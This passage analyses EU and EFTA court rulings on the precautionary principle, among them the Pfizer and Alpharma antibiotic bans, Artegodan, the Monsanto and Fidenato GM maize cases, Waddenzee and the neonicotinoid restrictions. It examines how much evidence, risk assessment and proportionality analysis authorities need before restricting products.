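The institutions also had expert reports from 1997 and 1998, in which the World Health Organization, the House of Lords science committee, the Dutch health council and others reviewed antibiotics in feed. Almost all of them wanted more research. Many also recommended ending the use of antibiotic growth promoters, immediately or gradually, and several singled out those that doctors used or might use, or that caused resistance to human medicines. These reports could not fill the gaps in the virginiamycin studies, but they made it difficult to dismiss the Danish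 concern as eccentric.

Pfizer argued that the available studies did not settle the matter. The Court agreed, but considered conclusive proof the wrong standard. Olivier Segnana's commentary *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), which analyses both judgments, reports the Court's conclusion that, given the research results and how serious the consequences could be, the institutions had not made a manifest error by finding a link possible and acting on it. The Court asked whether the institutions could reasonably take that view, without choosing between the two scientific camps.

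Pfizer also argued that even if resistance did pass to humans, little harm would follow, because Danish hospitals were treating the relevant infections successfully. The Court answered that the institutions had to consider the whole Community, not only Denmark, and that resistance was a worldwide problem and "a virtually irreversible phenomenon". The institutions could therefore protect drugs that doctors seldom used. Pfizer expected new antibiotics to replace any that failed, but the Court accepted that having several to choose from is valuable for medicine. Finally, Pfizer argued that the dangerous infections affected only patients with defective immune systems. The Court regarded protecting such patients as a valid aim in itself.

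SCAN was content to wait because monitoring would reveal any significant rise in resistance. The argument about irreversibility is important here because that plan is sensible only if stopping the drug would then reverse the rise. Otherwise, monitoring would detect the rise too late to prevent it.

### When an authority may depart from its own experts

SCAN had advised that the Danish evidence did not justify urgent measures, but the Council imposed an EU-wide ban anyway. Pfizer argued that departing from SCAN's advice made the ban unlawful. The Court disagreed because SCAN's role was advisory. SCAN had to give the institutions a reasoned analysis of the facts so that they could make an informed decision, but no provision obliged them to follow its conclusions.

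The Court also found that the Council had not ignored the opinion but had relied mainly on matters that SCAN had analysed. On one reading, SCAN accepted that resistance was developing and that a reservoir of resistance genes in animals was worrying, but it focused on Denmark and the near future, whereas the Council was concerned about the whole Community and a much longer period. The two bodies could therefore have agreed on the evidence and still differed about how much risk to tolerate.

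But part of the disagreement was about facts. SCAN was convinced that no danger would arise during the years needed for a full assessment, and the Council would not rely on that prediction. SCAN had also made a judgment that belonged to the Council when it called the Danish measure unjustified, because whether evidence justifies a ban depends partly on how much risk society should accept.

To keep expert advice from becoming pointless, the Court requires an institution that departs from its committee's opinion to give specific reasons for its own findings and to explain why it is disregarding the committee's. Segnana highlights the most demanding part of this rule, which is that the reasons must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". An institution therefore cannot reject a toxicological analysis just because the public is worried.

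According to the press release in Times Higher Education, the institution must also have examined all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, including the reasoning behind the committee's findings. If the measure is meant to protect health, the institution may depart from those findings only for that purpose. An authority could not, for example, overrule its experts to help domestic producers and then call the decision precautionary.

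The Court explained the division of roles in terms of legitimacy. The Commission exercises public authority under the political control of the European Parliament. SCAN's members had scientific legitimacy from their expertise, but voters had not chosen them and could not hold them to account. "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority," the Court wrote. Microbiology does not determine how much risk Europeans should run with their last-resort medicines, yet SCAN's members would have decided this if their opinion had been binding.

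Segnana defends this solution. He argues that scientists should not decide whether society accepts an uncertain risk, and that the duty to give reasons leaves judges something to check. His defence is convincing for deciding which risks are acceptable, but less so for a factual prediction such as SCAN's, because democratic accountability does not make anyone better at forecasting the spread of a gene. The main safeguard for such predictions is the requirement to give reasons at a comparable scientific level, and its value depends on how strictly courts apply it.

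### The rat study and the missing opinion in Alpharma

The Council had relied on the rat study, but no expert body had properly evaluated it. The Court held that SCAN's remark in the minutes was not a scientific opinion, because the committee had not adopted it under its rules of procedure and had given no reasons that could help the institutions form a view. The Commission and the Council argued that the Standing Committee for Feedingstuffs had analysed the study. That committee consisted of representatives of the member states under a Commission chairman, and it did not publish its scientific analysis. The Court refused to treat it as an independent scientific adviser.

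The directive did not require the institutions to consult SCAN before withdrawing an additive. But because institutions need sound advice, the Court held that in technically complex cases they may withdraw an authorisation without the competent committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances and "where there are adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity".

The Court decided that the rat study met this standard because the institutions had learned enough from SCAN's July opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's comments to take the new experiment into account. The Court applied this strict rule leniently. SCAN had written its opinion before it saw the experiment, and Pfizer's criticisms helped to show that the institutions understood the evidence against its product.

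The gap was bigger in Alpharma. The company's product, bacitracin zinc, was both a growth promoter and a human medicine. Sweden's request had named it, and SCAN had discussed the request, but the institutions banned bacitracin zinc without first obtaining SCAN's opinion on it. Another EU scientific committee had set up a working group on antibiotic resistance, which was due to report around the middle of 1999. The Council adopted the ban about six months before that.

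The Court of First Instance still upheld the ban. The institutions had SCAN's opinions on the other antibiotics they were withdrawing, and reports from international, European and national bodies on resistance in general and growth promoters in particular. According to the press release, they had also placed bacitracin zinc in one of the classes for which research suggested the highest risk of transfer. On that basis, they could take what the Court called a horizontal approach and reserve for medicine every antibiotic in the class that doctors also used. The directive's ground for reserving a substance for medical use supported this approach.

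Under the two rulings, an authority may act without a scientific opinion if it already has equivalent scientific knowledge from reliable sources and can explain how that knowledge applies to the product. Reports on a class of products may be enough if the products share the feature that makes them dangerous. For the antibiotics, that feature was their use in both feed and medicine. A general worry about modern farming would have given the institutions no information about bacitracin zinc.

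Alpharma is also most open to criticism on this point. Reasoning by class allows an authority to ban a product even when the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against related products, and the maker then has to show why its product is different. The virginiamycin ban in Pfizer rested on evidence specific to that product, including Danish experiments and a committee opinion. A lawyer defending a ban on a poorly studied product will therefore prefer to cite Alpharma, and the company's lawyer will reply that the Court called such cases exceptional.

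### The uncertainty paradox

*The Precautionary Principle and the Uncertainty Paradox* (2006), by Marjolein van Asselt and Ellen Vos, criticises the Pfizer judgment. The paradox arises when people acknowledge that science is uncertain but still expect it to provide certainty. In their view, the Court permitted precaution because scientists could not determine the risk, but then required a scientific assessment good enough to establish whether the risk was unacceptable. If scientists could produce such an assessment, there would be little need for precaution.

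In the virginiamycin case, SCAN, Denmark and Pfizer each had an incentive to claim more from the science than it could support, because scientific support would carry legal weight. SCAN wrote that nobody could carry out a full assessment without figures on the transfer of resistance, yet in the same opinion it said it was firmly convinced about what would not happen in the coming years. Denmark treated a rat experiment as evidence of what could happen in people. Pfizer treated the lack of conclusive studies as a reason not to ban its product.

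The requirement may also favour whoever already has the data. A manufacturer can call a possible side effect hypothetical when the evidence is missing only because the manufacturer never looked for it. An authority that wants to act must then find researchers to study the effect, and the product may stay on sale in the meantime.

The best reply is that the Court expected scientists to give reasons for suspecting that virginiamycin would make Synercid fail, but not to establish that it would or calculate how likely that was. Such reasons include resistant bacteria in treated animals, cross-resistance to human medicines and a gene that could move between bacteria. Scientists can be confident about each of these while remaining unsure whether Synercid will fail.

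A court must also limit the power to ban, because a precautionary ban can destroy a lawful business on incomplete evidence. The Court of First Instance regarded a thorough assessment as a procedural guarantee of scientific objectivity, especially important because the authority has so much discretion. Without that assessment, judges could review only whether the authority's fear was sincere.

This answers the objection where research has produced something to assess. It is much weaker where nobody has studied the danger or thought of the mechanism that would cause the harm. Prior approval rules deal with that situation better because they require the producer to supply evidence before selling. If a product is already on the market without such approval, the authority has no reason under the Pfizer test to treat a lack of research as evidence of danger.

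### Resistance in Danish animals after the ban

Denmark's monitoring programme, which SCAN had cited in its opinion, continued to test bacteria from farm animals. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues reported the results in *Antimicrobial Agents and Chemotherapy* in 2001. In broiler chickens, the share of *E. faecium* resistant to virginiamycin had risen from about a quarter in 1995 to about two-thirds in 1997, as use of the drug increased. By 2000, two years after Denmark banned the drug, the share had fallen to about one-third.

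Resistance rose and fell with the use of the drug, which supports the claim that virginiamycin was selecting resistant bacteria in animals. The level halved within three years, which complicates the Court's description of resistance as virtually irreversible. But a third of the bacteria were still resistant, and resistance did not always decline as soon as farmers stopped using a drug. Denmark had banned avoparcin, a growth promoter in the same family as vancomycin, in 1995. Resistance to that family then dropped steeply in broilers but stayed at around 20% in pigs for the next two years. The researchers found that in the pigs' bacteria, the genes for this resistance were linked to genes for resistance to the family that includes tylosin, so the use of tylosin helped both kinds of resistance persist. After farmers cut their use of tylosin, one of the four antibiotics in the Council's ban,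 the rate in pigs fell to about 6%.

These figures cover only bacteria in animals. They confirm the first part of Denmark's theory but not the part about patients, because they do not show how many people, if any, would have caught a streptogramin-resistant infection from livestock without the ban. The EU ended the use of the remaining antibiotic growth promoters in January 2006 without waiting for proof of harm to patients.

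## Cases where the evidence was too thin or the law demanded more

Pfizer and Alpharma lost even though nobody had proved that their antibiotics harmed people. In the same years other companies successfully challenged bans and withdrawals, usually without having to show that their products were safe. Some authorities had banned a whole category of goods without assessing the product in question. Others lacked the kind of evidence required by the law they were using.

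### Corn flakes in Norway

In April 1997 Kellogg's asked to sell fortified corn flakes in Norway. The corn flakes came from Germany and were already on sale elsewhere in Europe. Every 100 grams contained 7 mg of added iron and small amounts of three B vitamins. The Norwegian food authority refused because Norwegians had no nutritional need for the additions. When Kellogg's complained, the health ministry replied that it did not matter whether these corn flakes were dangerous. It argued that if it approved one fortified product, equal treatment would oblige it to approve them all, and people might then consume too much of some nutrients.

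Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's rules on free movement of goods to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Those rules prohibit import bans unless a country can justify them on grounds such as protecting human health. Disputes about the three countries go to the EFTA Court, which follows the relevant case law of the Court of Justice. The EFTA Court's corn flakes judgment of April 2001 appears in its report for 2000 and 2001 (EFTA Court, 2002).

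Norway made its health argument only in January 2000, two and a half years after the refusal, when it sent the EEA's enforcement body a scientific paper on iron. The human body can excrete only a limited amount of iron, so some people can accumulate too much. The government listed the main risk groups as about 20,000 people with two copies of a gene for hereditary iron overload, 500,000 to 600,000 people with one copy, healthy adult men, and women past the menopause. It conceded that it could not prove the corn flakes alone were a hazard.

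The EFTA Court accepted much of Norway's approach. A country may choose its own level of protection and consider all the iron in people's diets, including iron from products likely to reach the market later. But before it relies on precaution, it must identify the possible harm to health and evaluate the risk comprehensively, using the latest science. If the result is still uncertain, it may restrict the product, provided that considerable harm would be likely if the fear proved correct.

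Norway lost because it had not made such an assessment when it considered Kellogg's application. It had also been inconsistent, since it allowed producers to add up to 10 mg of iron per 100 grams of brown whey cheese, more than Kellogg's added to its corn flakes. The EFTA Court called the ministry's prediction about future applications "too hypothetical and conjectural". Officials could judge each new application on its merits, in light of the products on the market at the time. An authority may therefore take into account products it can reasonably foresee, but it may not assume that it will have to approve them.

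The date of the assessment was decisive, because Norway carried out a comprehensive one only during the court case and the judges had to consider the position in January 2000. By the time they ruled, a proposal to end the fortification of whey cheese was also forthcoming, and they saw no sign that Norway was using precaution to disguise protectionism. If Norway had done this work in 1997, it might well have been able to defend the same ban.

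### Denmark's rule for every vitamin and mineral

Denmark had a similar policy but applied it as a general rule. It allowed producers to add vitamins and minerals to correct a deficiency in a large part of the population (iodine in salt), to replace what processing had destroyed (vitamin C in fruit juice), to make a substitute resemble the traditional food (vitamin A in margarine), or to enrich foods that form a whole meal or serve a special purpose, such as baby food. It prohibited all other enriched foods, including those lawfully on sale elsewhere in the EU.

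The Danish government could point to older case law. In Sandoz (1983), the Court of Justice had let member states decide how far to protect their populations against additives while the science was unsettled. Ferri's survey in the *Nordic Journal of European Law* describes several similarly deferential judgments from the 1980s. In Melkunie (1984), for instance, the Court accepted a national limit on non-pathogenic micro-organisms in pasteurised milk, even if the micro-organisms might endanger only some particularly sensitive consumers.

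Denmark argued that it could not assess products one at a time because nobody could determine the critical dose of every vitamin or predict how much people would consume from all sources. It cited research indicating that vitamins A, D and B6 could be toxic even in relatively low doses. Denmark considered it enough that excessive intake could be harmful and that Danes did not need the added nutrients.

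In *Commission v Denmark* (2003), the Court of Justice accepted that national authorities have particularly wide discretion over substances such as vitamins, which are generally harmful only in excess, and that Denmark could require approval before sale. But free movement is the rule and the health exception is narrow, so the authority must show in each case that the product poses a "real risk" to public health. Denmark's rule did not distinguish between vitamins or levels of risk. Evidence about vitamin A could not justify keeping out a food for its extra vitamin C.

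Denmark did not have to prove the danger to show a "real risk", because the Court also cites the BSE rule that authorities need not wait for proof. "Real" here means "not hypothetical". The studies may be inconclusive, but the authority must have examined what they show about the substance it is banning. It may consider the lack of a nutritional need as part of that examination, but not as a substitute for it.

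The case also differs from Alpharma because the antibiotics banned there shared the feature that made them suspect, while the foods Denmark prohibited had in common only that Danish officials considered the additions unnecessary.

### Slimming drugs and a change of medical opinion

The Artegodan case was about medicines, which need approval before sale. The companies in the case made appetite suppressants related to amphetamine, including amfepramone and phentermine, which doctors had prescribed for obesity for many years. Germany suspected that the drugs caused primary pulmonary hypertension, a usually fatal disease of the lung arteries, and in 1995 it asked the EU's Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products to examine them.

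The committee concluded in 1996 that an international study had proven the link, and that the risk was higher when treatment lasted more than three months. The benefit was modest, since patients lost 2 to 5 kg on average and regained weight as soon as they stopped. The committee still recommended keeping the drugs on the market with stricter instructions, and the Commission agreed, limiting treatment to three months.

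In 1999 the same committee reached the opposite conclusion. It considered the risks unchanged but now judged the benefits by whether a drug produced significant weight loss over the long term (at least a year), and by that standard these drugs did not work. In March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw the drugs' authorisations within 30 days.

The directive on medicines allowed an authority to withdraw an authorisation only on listed grounds. The relevant ones were that a medicine "proves to be harmful in the normal conditions of use" or that its therapeutic efficacy is lacking. In the Court of First Instance's *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Commission admitted that the committee had used the same data in 1999 as in 1996. Two further published studies were too poor to add anything. The Commission said the change was in medical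 opinion, as several professional guidelines showed. It compared the drugs to streptomycin, which may still act against tuberculosis but had been abandoned by doctors for other treatments.

The Court held that a new consensus could justify withdrawing an existing authorisation only if new data or information supported it. It also found that none of the guidelines established the standard the committee had applied. Some passages covered clinical trials of new drugs, and others covered the treatment of obesity as a whole, including diet. The committee had also said it could not rule out damage to heart valves, but it had acknowledged that there was no solid evidence of an increased risk. The Court took the committee's statement to mean only that nobody could prove the risk did not exist.

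The Commission left out two arguments that might have strengthened its case. It did not claim that it had become less willing to accept the risk of a fatal disease in return for a few kilograms of short-term weight loss, or that two newer drugs had made the old ones a poor choice. The Court noted both omissions but did not say whether either argument would have succeeded. It accepted that an authority may withdraw a medicine without new data in one exceptional situation, when the authority acknowledges in detail that its own earlier assessment was wrong.

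### Precaution as a general principle, and the appeal

Artegodan is better known for its definition of the precautionary principle. As in Alpharma, the Court of First Instance used other Treaty articles to extend the principle beyond environmental policy. It concluded that precaution was a general principle covering health, consumer safety and the environment. Authorities must act against "specific potential risks" to these interests and give their protection priority over economic interests.

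The BSE judgments had allowed the institutions to act under uncertainty, and Artegodan goes further by describing a duty to act. The authority must suspend or withdraw a medicine if new data raise serious doubts about its safety or efficacy and those doubts make the balance of its benefits and risks unfavourable. The Commission could not rely on this duty to defend its decisions because it had no new data.

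The priority of health over economic interests did not help it either, because removing a medicine can also harm patients. The Court treated the need to keep a range of treatments available as a reason to leave a drug on sale when there is no solid evidence against it.

The Court of First Instance could have decided the case without discussing precaution. According to its press release, its first reason for annulling the decisions was that the Commission lacked competence. National authorities had approved the drugs, and the Commission did not gain the power to withdraw those approvals by harmonising their terms in 1996. The Court added that the decisions would have been unlawful even if the Commission had had that power.

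The Commission appealed and lost in July 2003. The Court of Justice (2003) held that the provision the Commission had used did not empower it to order the withdrawal of authorisations originally granted under purely national procedures. That was enough to decide the appeal, so it did not rule on the lower court's account of precaution or its requirement of new data. Both remain useful authority, but lawyers should cite them only as the lower court's view.

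### Italy's ban on food from modified maize

Until 2003, a simplified EU procedure let companies sell some foods made from genetically modified plants after notifying the Commission, if the foods were "substantially equivalent" to conventional ones. Monsanto and other companies used this procedure between December 1997 and October 1998 for products such as flour and oil from several lines of modified maize. They submitted a British expert committee's opinion that the foods were substantially equivalent and safe.

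The Italian government objected that the foods still contained traces of modified protein and that nobody had carried out a full risk assessment. In August 2000 it suspended their sale under a safeguard clause in the EU regulation on novel foods. The clause required detailed grounds for considering a food a danger to human health, based on new information or a reassessment of existing information.

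A week before the ban, Italy's national health institute had confirmed the traces of protein but concluded that the foods did not appear to present any danger. In September the EU's Scientific Committee on Food found no specific scientific grounds for concern in the material Italy had submitted. According to Dąbrowska's *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*, the Commission then drafted a decision against the ban but never put it to a formal vote. Several governments distrusted the simplified procedure, and the EU had in practice stopped authorising modified organisms in 1998. The companies therefore sued in an Italian administrative court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice.

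In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003), the Court of Justice upheld the simplified procedure. It treated substantial equivalence as a method of comparison for identifying hazards that need a full assessment, not as a safety assessment in itself. Two foods could be equivalent despite traces of modified protein if the traces posed no risk to health. The procedure was compatible with the precautionary principle partly because member states could still use the safeguard clause after a food had gone on sale.

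Italy was therefore entitled to use the clause without challenging the procedure beforehand. But a member state first had to carry out a risk assessment that was "as complete as possible given the particular circumstances", according to the ruling as reproduced by Times Higher Education. The Court left it to the Italian judges to apply this requirement to the ban, which had little evidence to support it. Dąbrowska cites the Advocate General's observation that none of the parties, including the Italian government, had claimed that the foods posed a health risk.

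Italy's underlying complaint was that the procedure demanded too little from producers. The complaint was reasonable, because a company could start selling after a comparison with ordinary maize, while a government that wanted to stop the sales had to assess the risk itself. But a missing assessment is not evidence of danger, so the remedy was to change the law. The EU did so the same month by adopting a regulation that abolished the simplified procedure for genetically modified food.

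### Why Fidenato could not rely on a lower threshold

The new regulation had its own emergency clause, Article 34. It applies when it is evident that an authorised product is likely to pose a serious risk to human health, animal health or the environment, or when an opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) shows an urgent need to suspend or change an authorisation.

In 2013 Italy asked the Commission to take emergency measures against MON 810, an EU-authorised maize that Monsanto had modified to resist insects, and submitted new studies by its own research institutes. The Commission saw no urgency, and Italy imposed its own ban. EFSA then found no new evidence in the studies that would justify emergency measures. Giorgio Fidenato and other farmers who had planted the maize faced criminal charges, and the Italian court asked whether the precautionary principle could support a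 ban when the risk was neither evident nor serious. The Italian government argued that it could.

*Az elővigyázatosság mint az élelmiszerjog általános elve kontra technológiai innováció* (Hegyes, 2025) describes how Advocate General Michal Bobek answered by comparing Article 7 of the General Food Law with Article 34. Article 7 protects human health and applies when an authority is still uncertain after examining all the available information. Article 34 also protects animals and the environment, but it requires much more certainty. In 2011, the Court of Justice had already interpreted it as requiring a significant risk that clearly endangers one of those interests. New information based on reliable scientific data must establish that risk.

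The Court of Justice agreed with Bobek in September 2017 that a member state may take emergency measures under Article 34 only if it meets the conditions in that article. The precautionary principle can help a court interpret unclear wording, but an authority cannot use it to replace a strict condition with an easier one. A modified crop reaches the market only after the authorities have applied precaution in authorising it, so a government that wants to reopen the question must bring new evidence.

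An authority can still act before harm is proven. The beef directives also required a serious hazard to be likely, and the Commission met that condition in 1996 with SEAC's unconfirmed explanation for ten cases. Italy, by contrast, relied on studies in which EFSA found nothing new of importance.

According to Hegyes, Bobek also warned that precaution could become an all-purpose argument against innovation if it covered every kind of risk to every kind of interest. The opposite concern is that an authorisation may be wrong, and that a maker has little reason to look for problems once its product is on sale. Article 34 allows for the possibility that an authorisation was wrong, but someone other than the maker may have to pay for the research.

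### Plant extracts and two levels of evidence

The EU's regulation on substances added to food (No 1925/2006) sets different measures for different levels of evidence. If scientists have identified a harmful effect, the Commission may ban the substance or restrict its use. If they have identified only a possible harm and uncertainty persists, the Commission places the substance under scrutiny. Companies can then submit safety data, and the Commission has four years to decide what to do.

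In 2021 the Commission applied the regulation to hydroxyanthracene derivatives, a family of laxative compounds found in aloe, senna and some other plants. It banned several compounds, along with aloe leaf preparations that contain them, and placed preparations from other plants under scrutiny. EFSA had advised treating the whole family as capable of damaging DNA and causing cancer unless specific data showed otherwise, but had also reported continuing uncertainty about the extracts.

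The General Court annulled the entries in November 2024, in cases brought by Aloe Vera of Europe (T-189/21) and the Italian company Aboca (T-302/21). EFSA had advised presuming a compound dangerous until someone proves otherwise. That is a sensible way to handle missing data, but it fits the conditions for putting a substance on the scrutiny list more easily than those for putting it on the banned list.

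### Who has to prove what

Whether uncertainty favours the authority or the company depends largely on whether the product needs approval. If the product can circulate freely, the authority has to justify any restriction, which Norway and Denmark both failed to do.

A company applying for authorisation of a medicine must prove that it works and is safe. Once the medicine is authorised, the burden of proof shifts to the authority. The law presumes that the benefits outweigh the risks, and an authority that wants to withdraw the medicine must show that a ground for withdrawal exists. In Artegodan this presumption lasted five years, after which the company had to apply for renewal and the authority re-examined the medicine in light of the monitoring results.

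The Court of First Instance requires the authority to produce "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts about a drug's safety or efficacy, but the authority does not have to resolve those doubts. The manufacturers complained that this forced them to prove again that their drugs were safe. The Court disagreed, because the authority must still produce the evidence that creates the doubt.

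Governments cannot avoid the burden by requiring approval for everything, since that also restricts trade. In Queisser Pharma (2017), the Court of Justice considered a German ban on adding amino acids to food unless the producer obtained a temporary exemption. As Hegyes explains, such a scheme is lawful if a risk assessment supports it and the authority refuses approval only when there is a real risk to public health. The procedure must also be easy to use, lead to a decision within a reasonable time and allow the producer to challenge a refusal.

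In his opinion on that case, Bobek suggested that a government needs a solid and convincing initial case to require approval, but not an exhaustive review of the science. A government may therefore have enough evidence to require approval for a product even when it has too little to ban it.

The Waddenzee case of 2004 applied the strictest version of the precautionary principle. It concerned cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected area of tidal flats off the Dutch coast. Every year the Dutch authorities licensed boats to dredge cockles from the seabed, and two conservation groups challenged the licences. Under the EU's Habitats Directive, a project likely to have a significant effect on a protected site needs an assessment, and the authority may approve it only after making sure that it will not damage the site's integrity.

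The Court of Justice interpreted both requirements in light of the precautionary principle. An assessment is necessary unless objective information rules out a significant effect. The authority may then approve the project only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains about the absence of harm. Under the Habitats Directive, the authority must therefore refuse a licence if such doubt remains, whereas the institutions in Pfizer were permitted to ban a product under uncertainty.

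"Likely" is therefore a much easier condition to meet in Waddenzee than in Fidenato. In Waddenzee it determined whether a project in a protected area had to be examined before going ahead, so a possibility that nobody could exclude was enough. In Fidenato it determined whether a government could take emergency action against a crop that had already passed an examination. The Waddenzee standard does not extend to products that need no approval, because the directive behind that standard prohibits the activity until the authority is satisfied.

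The table lists these conditions alongside the evidence in each case. The conditions under another statute, such as the AI Act, depend on that statute's own wording.

| Law and case | What the authority had to show | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinary directives (BSE, 1998) | A disease or other cause is likely to be a serious hazard | Ten patients with a new form of CJD, no other credible explanation, and doubts about existing controls | Met |
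| Feed additives directive (Alpharma, 2002) | "Serious reasons concerning human health" for reserving an antibiotic for medical use | Expert reports on resistance and opinions on related antibiotics, but none on the product itself | Met |
| Health exception in the EEA Agreement (Kellogg's, 2001) | The ban is justified to protect human health | No nutritional need; a paper on iron two and a half years after the refusal | Failed |
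| Health exception in the EC Treaty (Commission v Denmark, 2003) | The ban is justified to protect human health | Studies of some vitamins, used to support a rule for all vitamins and minerals | Failed |
| Medicines directive (Artegodan, 2002) | The medicine "proves to be harmful" or lacks therapeutic efficacy | The data of 1996, judged by a new standard | Failed; the appeal court ruled only on the Commission's powers |
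| Novel foods regulation, Article 12 (Monsanto Agricoltura Italia, 2003) | Detailed grounds for considering that the food endangers human health | Traces of modified protein, which Italy's own institute did not consider dangerous | Left to the Italian court, which had to look for a risk assessment as complete as possible |
| Regulation on genetically modified food, Article 34 (Fidenato, 2017) | It is evident that an authorised product is likely to pose a serious risk | Italian studies in which EFSA found no new grounds for emergency measures | Precaution could not lower the threshold |
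| Regulation on substances added to food, Article 8 (Aloe Vera of Europe and Aboca, 2024) | For a ban, an identified harmful effect; for scrutiny, possible harm and continuing uncertainty | EFSA's presumption that the whole family of compounds is harmful, with uncertainty about the extracts | Entries annulled |
| Habitats Directive, Article 6(3) (Waddenzee, 2004) | To approve a project, that it will not damage the integrity of the site | Dispute over the effects of cockle dredging | The authority must refuse if reasonable scientific doubt remains |

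## Choosing the measure: alternatives, costs and the duty to review

An authority with a legal power and enough evidence to use it must still decide what to do. It might ban a product, cap the dose, allow only some uses, approve it for a short period or require a warning label. The main legal limit on that choice is proportionality, a test with three steps. The measure must be suitable for its aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that the authority must choose the least burdensome measure that would work. Finally, its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

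Each step is easier with figures. A transport ministry can compare a lower speed limit with a warning sign by estimating how many accidents each would prevent. An authority relying on the precautionary principle often has no such estimates, because nobody knows how large the risk is. The EU courts still apply all three steps in these cases but require less proof at each. This helps an authority only up to a point, as two judgments of 17 May 2018 about pesticides and bees show. The General Court upheld the restrictions in Bayer (T-429/13) but annulled most of those in BASF Agro (T-584/13).

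### Restrictions on three insecticides

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through the whole plant, so insecticide coated on the seed can later reach the nectar and pollen. The EU had approved three of them, clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam. After new studies in 2012, the Commission asked EFSA to look again at the danger to bees.

In January 2013 EFSA reported acute risks to honeybees from dust that drifts off treated seed during sowing. For some crops it also found risks from nectar and pollen, or from guttation fluid, the droplets that young plants exude. For many other uses it lacked the data to say whether there was a risk.

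In May 2013 the Commission banned the three substances on about 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed, soya and sunflowers, except in greenhouses or as a spray after flowering. It also banned farmers from using them on the seed or soil of cereals sown between January and June, or as a spray on any cereal. Amateur gardeners could no longer use them at all. Farmers could still sow treated winter cereals. The manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, sued.

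EFSA's figures covered individual bees, but the pesticides regulation protects the survival and development of colonies. Everyone agreed that losing enough bees would endanger a colony, but not on how many that was. The Commission thought losses above 3.5% were not negligible, Bayer mentioned 7%, and Syngenta cited a study by its own employees that put the figure above 20%. The General Court of the European Union held that the Commission could act before scientists had settled the threshold.

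Suitability was hardest to show for spraying, which EFSA had not yet assessed. The Commission could restrict an unassessed use if it could reasonably assume that the risks were similar to those of the assessed uses. It argued that the chemical travels from the leaves into the pollen, but the judges found this insufficient because it rested on a single study of a different and less toxic neonicotinoid. The Commission also argued that spray falls on the soil and the roots take it up. The judges accepted this as sufficient because the companies had not shown that the chemicals break down too quickly to matter.

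On necessity, the companies proposed milder measures. Sowing machines could carry filters or deflectors to control the dust, labels could give stricter instructions, and governments could monitor bees more closely. The Commission had reasons to doubt each of them. Italian research had found that the finest dust escaped the filters. EFSA could not quantify how well deflectors worked, and no deflector could keep the insecticide out of nectar. Monitoring collects information about a risk but does not prevent it. Bayer told the judges that about 80% of people read labels always or most of the time, but the figure in the survey it submitted was 66%.

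The General Court found that the Commission had not manifestly exceeded what was necessary, and it did not require proof that the alternatives would fail. This puts milder measures at a disadvantage, because their effect is often as uncertain as the risk, while a prohibition at least ends the exposure it covers, provided people obey it. The judges used this argument to uphold even the ban on indoor use by amateurs. They accepted that a product used indoors as instructed was unlikely to harm bees, but reasoned that some buyers might use it outdoors.

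### How much cost analysis the courts require

The last step of the test is to weigh the measure's disadvantages against its aim. The Commission had committed in its 2000 guidelines to comparing the likely consequences of acting and not acting, but the companies complained that it had never carried out an impact assessment for the neonicotinoids.

The General Court held that the guidelines do not prescribe a format or require a formal written report. Precise calculations will usually be impossible because they depend on facts that are unknown. The authority must still have acquainted itself with the positive and negative effects, economic and otherwise, of acting and of doing nothing, and have taken them into account.

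The Commission's proof was an internal note to the responsible commissioner, dated 21 January 2013. In an annex, officials listed the main results of the Humboldt study, which the manufacturers had commissioned and which covered how a ban would affect the economy, jobs and the environment. They added that they lacked a complete overview of alternative products and that environmental groups wanted a total ban. Bayer later dismissed this as four bullet points summarising somebody else's work.

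The judges were satisfied, partly for two further reasons. National governments could authorise a pesticide for up to 120 days in an emergency, even for a use the EU had not approved, if farmers had no alternative. And Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses of neonicotinoids for several years without reporting any harm to productivity. Syngenta objected that "if one does not look one will not find". The judges held that the Commission could rely on the lack of reports, because it had been discussing the restrictions with the four governments for months and none had raised a problem.

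BASF Agro concerned fipronil, another insecticide that the Commission restricted in 2013. The Commission had allowed its use only on greenhouse crops and on the seeds of leeks, onions, shallots and brassicas that farmers harvest before flowering. The Court annulled these limits because the Commission had acted "without first having assessed the consequences of its action" against those of inaction. The trade magazine New Food quoted the Court's words in *Bayer assessing legal options after EU court upholds neonicotinoid restrictions*, and the Court's press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), gives the same reason.

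The annulment did not mean that fipronil was safe for bees. According to Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions*, the ban on selling treated seeds remained in force because BASF did not sell such seeds itself, so the ban did not directly concern it.

The two cases set a low minimum for the assessment. A short note can be enough if officials write it before the decision and it covers both acting and waiting. If there is no assessment, a court may strike down the measure even if the science behind it is good.

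Bayer appealed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the appeal in May 2021 (C-499/18 P), but its reasoning leaves the duty less certain than BASF Agro suggests. The Court said that the pesticides regulation prescribes only a risk assessment and sets no particular method for checking proportionality. It then rejected Bayer's complaint "even assuming" that the Commission had a separate obligation to examine the consequences of action and inaction. The Court did say that the Commission had actually compared those consequences, rather than merely informing itself of them. An authority would still be unwise to read the ruling as permission to skip the comparison, because proportionality applies in any event, and it is hard to show that a measure is proportionate without having weighed its consequences.

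### A limit on a fuel additive and an eighteen-month approval

In two cases from 2010, the EU institutions had chosen something between a ban and doing nothing.

Afton Chemical made MMT, a manganese compound that raises the octane rating of petrol. Some studies suggested that MMT might harm health and damage the equipment that cleans exhaust gases, but the evidence was disputed. The European Parliament and the Council limited MMT instead of banning it, with a cap of 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. They also required a label at filling stations so that drivers could avoid fuel with metallic additives.

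The Court of Justice upheld both the cap and the label. Afton had pointed out that the Commission's impact assessment for the directive did not propose a limit on MMT. The Court replied that the assessment did not bind the Parliament and the Council, which as legislators were free to choose another measure. A legislature therefore has more freedom than the Commission had in BASF Agro, where the duty to consider costs applied when the Commission used a delegated power under its own published guidelines.

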